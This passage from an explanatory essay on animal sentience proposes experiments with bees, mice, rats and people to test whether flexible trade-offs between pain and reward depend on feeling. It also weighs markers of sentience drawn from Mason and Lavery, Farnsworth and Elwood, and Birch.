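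Researchers could measure the sugar concentration needed to get a bee to land on a feeder it remembers as hot, and then the concentration needed to keep it there. If the bee lands for 25% sugar but needs 40% to stay, present heat counts for more than remembered heat. The researchers would have to repeat both measurements at an unheated feeder, because landing and staying are different decisions even without heat.

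Equal rates would support claim 3 and fit the part of claim 5 that says feeling evolved to value memories. A large gap would fit Brown's objection that pain captures attention and count against the idea that feeling evolved to make comparisons accurate. But a stored, unfelt value could also produce equal rates, and a circuit like the worm's tyramine loop could also produce a gap. Dread could even reverse the gap by making remembered heat count for more than present heat.

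In the second part of their capuchin experiment, Addessi and colleagues taught the monkeys to exchange tokens, such as brass hooks and plastic tubes, for the three foods. When the monkeys chose between tokens, the better food was worth more relative to the others than when they chose between the foods themselves. In 13 of 25 sessions the researchers couldn't measure all the exchange rates, because the monkey always chose the same token from at least one pair. The monkeys may have disliked waiting the few seconds it took to exchange each token, or they may have chosen by the kind of token and ignored the number. Exchange rates can evidently shift when an animal chooses between things that aren't in front of it, even if nothing hurts. A gap between the bees' exchange rates would therefore be evidence about pain only if it was larger than the gap between their rates for sugar they could taste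 and sugar they remembered.

### Combinations the animal has never met

Farnsworth and Elwood propose testing trade-offs in situations so new that an inbuilt rule is unlikely to fit them. An experimenter could teach a mouse that a blue light means a weak electric shock and a green light a strong one. On other days, the mouse would learn that a low tone means one drop of sweetened milk and a high tone means five. In the test, the mouse would encounter a light and a tone together for the first time and have to decide whether to enter a chamber. Only its first response to each combination would count, because after that it could start to form a habit.

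If mice entered for five drops and a weak shock, stayed out for one drop and a strong shock, and were divided over the other two combinations, this would support claim 3, because they would be combining values they had learned separately. If they needed practice with each combination, or followed the light regardless of the tone, that would count against a single scale for milk and shocks. It would also weaken claim 2, that animals came to need a common currency, because the mice would be managing without one. The experiment would need many mice, because each makes only four choices that count, and averages could again hide abrupt switches in individuals.

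Passing would be poor evidence for claim 4, since a chess program can also evaluate positions that have never occurred before.

Farnsworth and Elwood look for four kinds of evidence before they attribute pain to an animal. The animal should have a model of itself and its surroundings, be able to respond to the same thing in more than one way, plan ahead, and make sensible choices when facing harm without following a preset rule. The last is difficult to establish. When experimenters briefly touched crayfish with a hot soldering iron, some grabbed its shaft instead of backing away. Although they can't have inherited a rule specific to soldering irons, they may have been following an inherited rule to grab whatever attacks them. In another experiment, ants in a T-shaped maze seldom switched arms while the sugar rewards stayed the same, and switched more when the rewards changed. Farnsworth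 and Elwood point out that a simple rule, to explore when the reward changes, would be enough to explain this.

### What can happen without experience?

An animal with an unfelt scale could pass all the tests so far, so to test claim 4, researchers need something that an animal can do only if it feels. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery, biologists at the University of Guelph, propose narrowing the search by not counting a behaviour as a marker of sentience if it also occurs in systems that work without experience. For comparison, they use plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain), and people who are unaware of what they are responding to.

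These systems can do a surprising amount. A rat's isolated spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks, and then learns faster with the other leg. Rats without a cerebrum cry out when injured, lick the injury and attack, though they go back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. They also take in more sugar after going without food. Pigeons without a cerebrum can learn to peck a key depending on whether a light signals food. By this standard, licking a wound, learning to avoid a shock and eating more when hungry are poor markers of sentience.

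A rat without a cerebrum eats more when hungry, which is one part of a trade-off. Researchers could test whether it would eat less sugar if the sugar came with a pinch, and whether hunger would offset the effect of the pinch. If so, Mason and Lavery would have to reject such trade-offs as a marker of sentience. However, they find surgery to remove the cerebrum disturbing and would prefer new experiments on plants and temporarily unaware people.

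The demand depends on the assumption that these systems feel nothing. That is easy to accept for an isolated spinal cord, since damage below the brain doesn't take away people's consciousness. It is harder to accept for a rat that still has its brainstem, which Panksepp thought generates conscious feelings. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that some researchers disagree with them about this, and that it is almost as hard to be sure feeling is absent as that it is present.

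A behaviour isn't a good marker just because these systems lack it. For example, potatoes can't play chess, but a computer can. So Mason and Lavery also ask whether any proposed marker always goes with reported feelings in people.

### Trading without awareness

Nobody seems to know whether trade-offs depend on awareness. Researchers could test this by offering people money to accept brief, painful heat. Before each offer, a shape would indicate how hot it would be, and on some trials a second image would mask the shape so that people couldn't consciously see it. Suppose people wanted £1 after a visible shape that meant mild heat and £5 after one that meant strong heat. If they wanted £3 after either shape when it was hidden, that would suggest that awareness matters, which would fit claim 4. If they still wanted £1 and £5, they could evidently make this trade-off equally well without consciously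 seeing the shape.

Masking the shapes also removes information, so the researchers would need a third condition in which people could see the shapes but identify them no more accurately than the hidden ones. A more serious problem is that the shape is separate from the pain, so someone who didn't see the shape might still feel uneasy, and that unease could determine the price.

Mason and Lavery similarly argue that learning experiments can test whether a reward or punishment has to be felt only by hiding the reward or punishment itself. They suggest giving people a lever, a button and a switch with hardly any instructions. One might deliver a rewarding drug in amounts too small to notice, another might flash angry faces that people don't consciously see, and the third would do nothing. If people came to prefer the one that delivered the drug, they would have learned from a reward they couldn't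 feel. Researchers could turn this into a trade-off by making that one harder to operate and measuring how much extra effort people put in.

Parts of such an experiment have already been done. Besides the masked-face studies, Mason and Lavery describe an experiment in which people tried to keep the temperature on one hand steady. They learned to tolerate more heat without realising it, whether or not they could report the temperature changes that were training them, but presumably they could still feel that their hand was hot. In another study, hidden pictures of pizza or pie selectively changed how people responded when they had eaten their fill. This suggests that an unseen picture can influence behaviour according to what the food is worth at that moment, but the researchers had told people what to do.

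Adding a delay would make the experiment more relevant to memory. People with blindsight can open their hand to the right width for an object they report not seeing, but not if they have to wait two seconds before reaching for it. If hidden signals of pain or reward also lost their influence within seconds, and felt ones didn't, this would support the idea that feeling helps to value memories. The drink experiment is some evidence against this, because masked smiles affected how much thirsty students poured, and they must have poured more than two seconds after the smiles appeared.

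### Reducing the unpleasantness alone

If a drug could give a rat something like pain asymbolia, so that it noticed injuries but wasn't bothered by them, researchers could test whether the unpleasantness of pain determines how much weight the rat gives pain against other needs. They would first measure how much food a rat needed before it would cross a floor that gave it shocks. They would also train it to press one lever after a weak shock and another after a strong one, to check that it could tell them apart.

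If the drugged rat still pressed the correct lever but crossed the floor for less food than before, the result would support claim 3 and fit claim 4. The rat should still trade food for warmth at the same rate, because otherwise the drug might just have made food more attractive. If the drug made pain less unpleasant but the rat needed as much food as before to cross, something other than unpleasantness would be determining how much food it needed.

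It is hard to know whether the drug has made the pain less unpleasant for the rat. Starting with people would help, because they can rate a shock's strength and unpleasantness separately and say how much money they would want for accepting another. If the unpleasantness rating fell by half and the price didn't change, that would be strong evidence against claim 4 in people. If both fell, that would support claim 4, though the drug might have reduced an unfelt value that affects both the rating and the price.

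A weaker reaction to harm doesn't prove that the harm feels less unpleasant. For example, morphine makes rats slower to pull their tails away from something harmful even when their spinal cords are disconnected from their brains. The local anaesthetic lidocaine makes the leaves of a mimosa plant respond less to a lit match.

The experiments in which ondansetron preserved rats' liking for sugar water come close to this test. They are relevant to claim 5 because the drug changed a value the rats used later. But they would be more informative with a separate check that the drugged rats could still detect their illness.

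In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, six rats chose between different numbers of flavoured pellets while researchers used light to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex on half the trials in a session. On average, one pellet of the preferred flavour was worth about 1.65 of the other, whether or not the region was silenced. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The same method could test brain regions thought to make pain unpleasant if shocks replaced one of the flavours.

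### Do the markers go together?

If flexible trade-offs depend on feeling, species that make them should tend to have other markers of sentience too. The blog post *The edge of sentience in animals* lists the eight markers that Birch and his colleagues at the London School of Economics use. Three are anatomical: nociceptors, a brain region that combines the senses, and a connection between the two. The other five are behavioural: painkillers change how the animal responds to harm, and the animal makes trade-offs, protects injuries flexibly, learns new ways to avoid harm, and seeks out painkillers when injured.

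Researchers could test for all eight markers in a wide range of species, using tasks suited to each animal's body and senses. Claim 4 would gain some support if species with flexible trade-offs had most of the other markers and species without them had few. It would lose some support if trade-offs appeared in species regardless of the other markers. The results could also bear on claim 1, because animals with nociception, memory and learning but none of the more demanding markers would be good models of a pre-sentient ancestor. Researchers could also test reversal learning, in which an animal learns that a rule has switched, because Brown and Birch report that its link with trade-offs is still unknown.

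A cluster of markers could have other causes. Closely related species inherit many traits together, so finding the same markers in 20 kinds of mouse would provide little more evidence than finding them in one. Large brains and active lives might also produce several of the markers without any feeling.

A set of markers is stronger evidence of sentience if the markers are independent. Suppose the odds that an animal is sentient start at 1 to 100, and each marker is twice as likely in a sentient animal as in one that isn't. Eight independent markers would double the odds eight times, to 256 to 100, which is a probability of about 72%. If all eight were signs of one thing, such as a large brain, they would double the odds only once, and the probability would be about 2%. If each marker were equally likely with or without sentience, the odds wouldn't change. This is why Mason and Lavery object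 to long lists of markers that unfeeling systems also have.

### Checking the tests

To know how much more likely a marker is in sentient animals than in others, researchers would need some animals they already knew were sentient and some they knew were not. People can report what they feel, but the drink experiment showed the limits of such reports. If people in the masked heat experiment demanded the right prices but reported no unease, researchers would have no undisputed way to tell whether unfelt affect had guided those people or whether they had been faintly uneasy without noticing.

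In a limited sense, animals can report their internal states. Mason and Lavery describe rats that learned to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and another when they hadn't received it. When the rats were exposed to a cat, they pressed the first lever. Anti-anxiety drugs also stopped rats from using the anxiety drug as a cue. Levers like these would measure a rat's state independently of what it was willing to trade, which Cabanac's animal experiments didn't do.

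A rat might still press the right lever the way someone with blindsight guesses correctly. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring more than 90% correct answers, since unaware people and pigeons without a cerebrum seem to manage 60 or 70% at best. They also suggest penalizing mistakes and letting the animal decline to answer. These measures would rule out weak, uncertain signals, but an unfelt signal could also be strong and reliable.

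They would therefore put people through the same tasks while asking what they experienced. If people could pass only when they reported a feeling, the task would be a better marker of feeling in rats, whose brains are fairly similar to ours. It would be weaker evidence about bees and crabs, whose nervous systems might do the same job in a different way. Brown and Birch accept that researchers have to begin with imperfect markers and revise the list as they learn which ones occur together and what mechanisms produce them. But if all the markers tracked flexible, unfelt valuation, they could still occur together, and researchers could mistake that for evidence of feeling.
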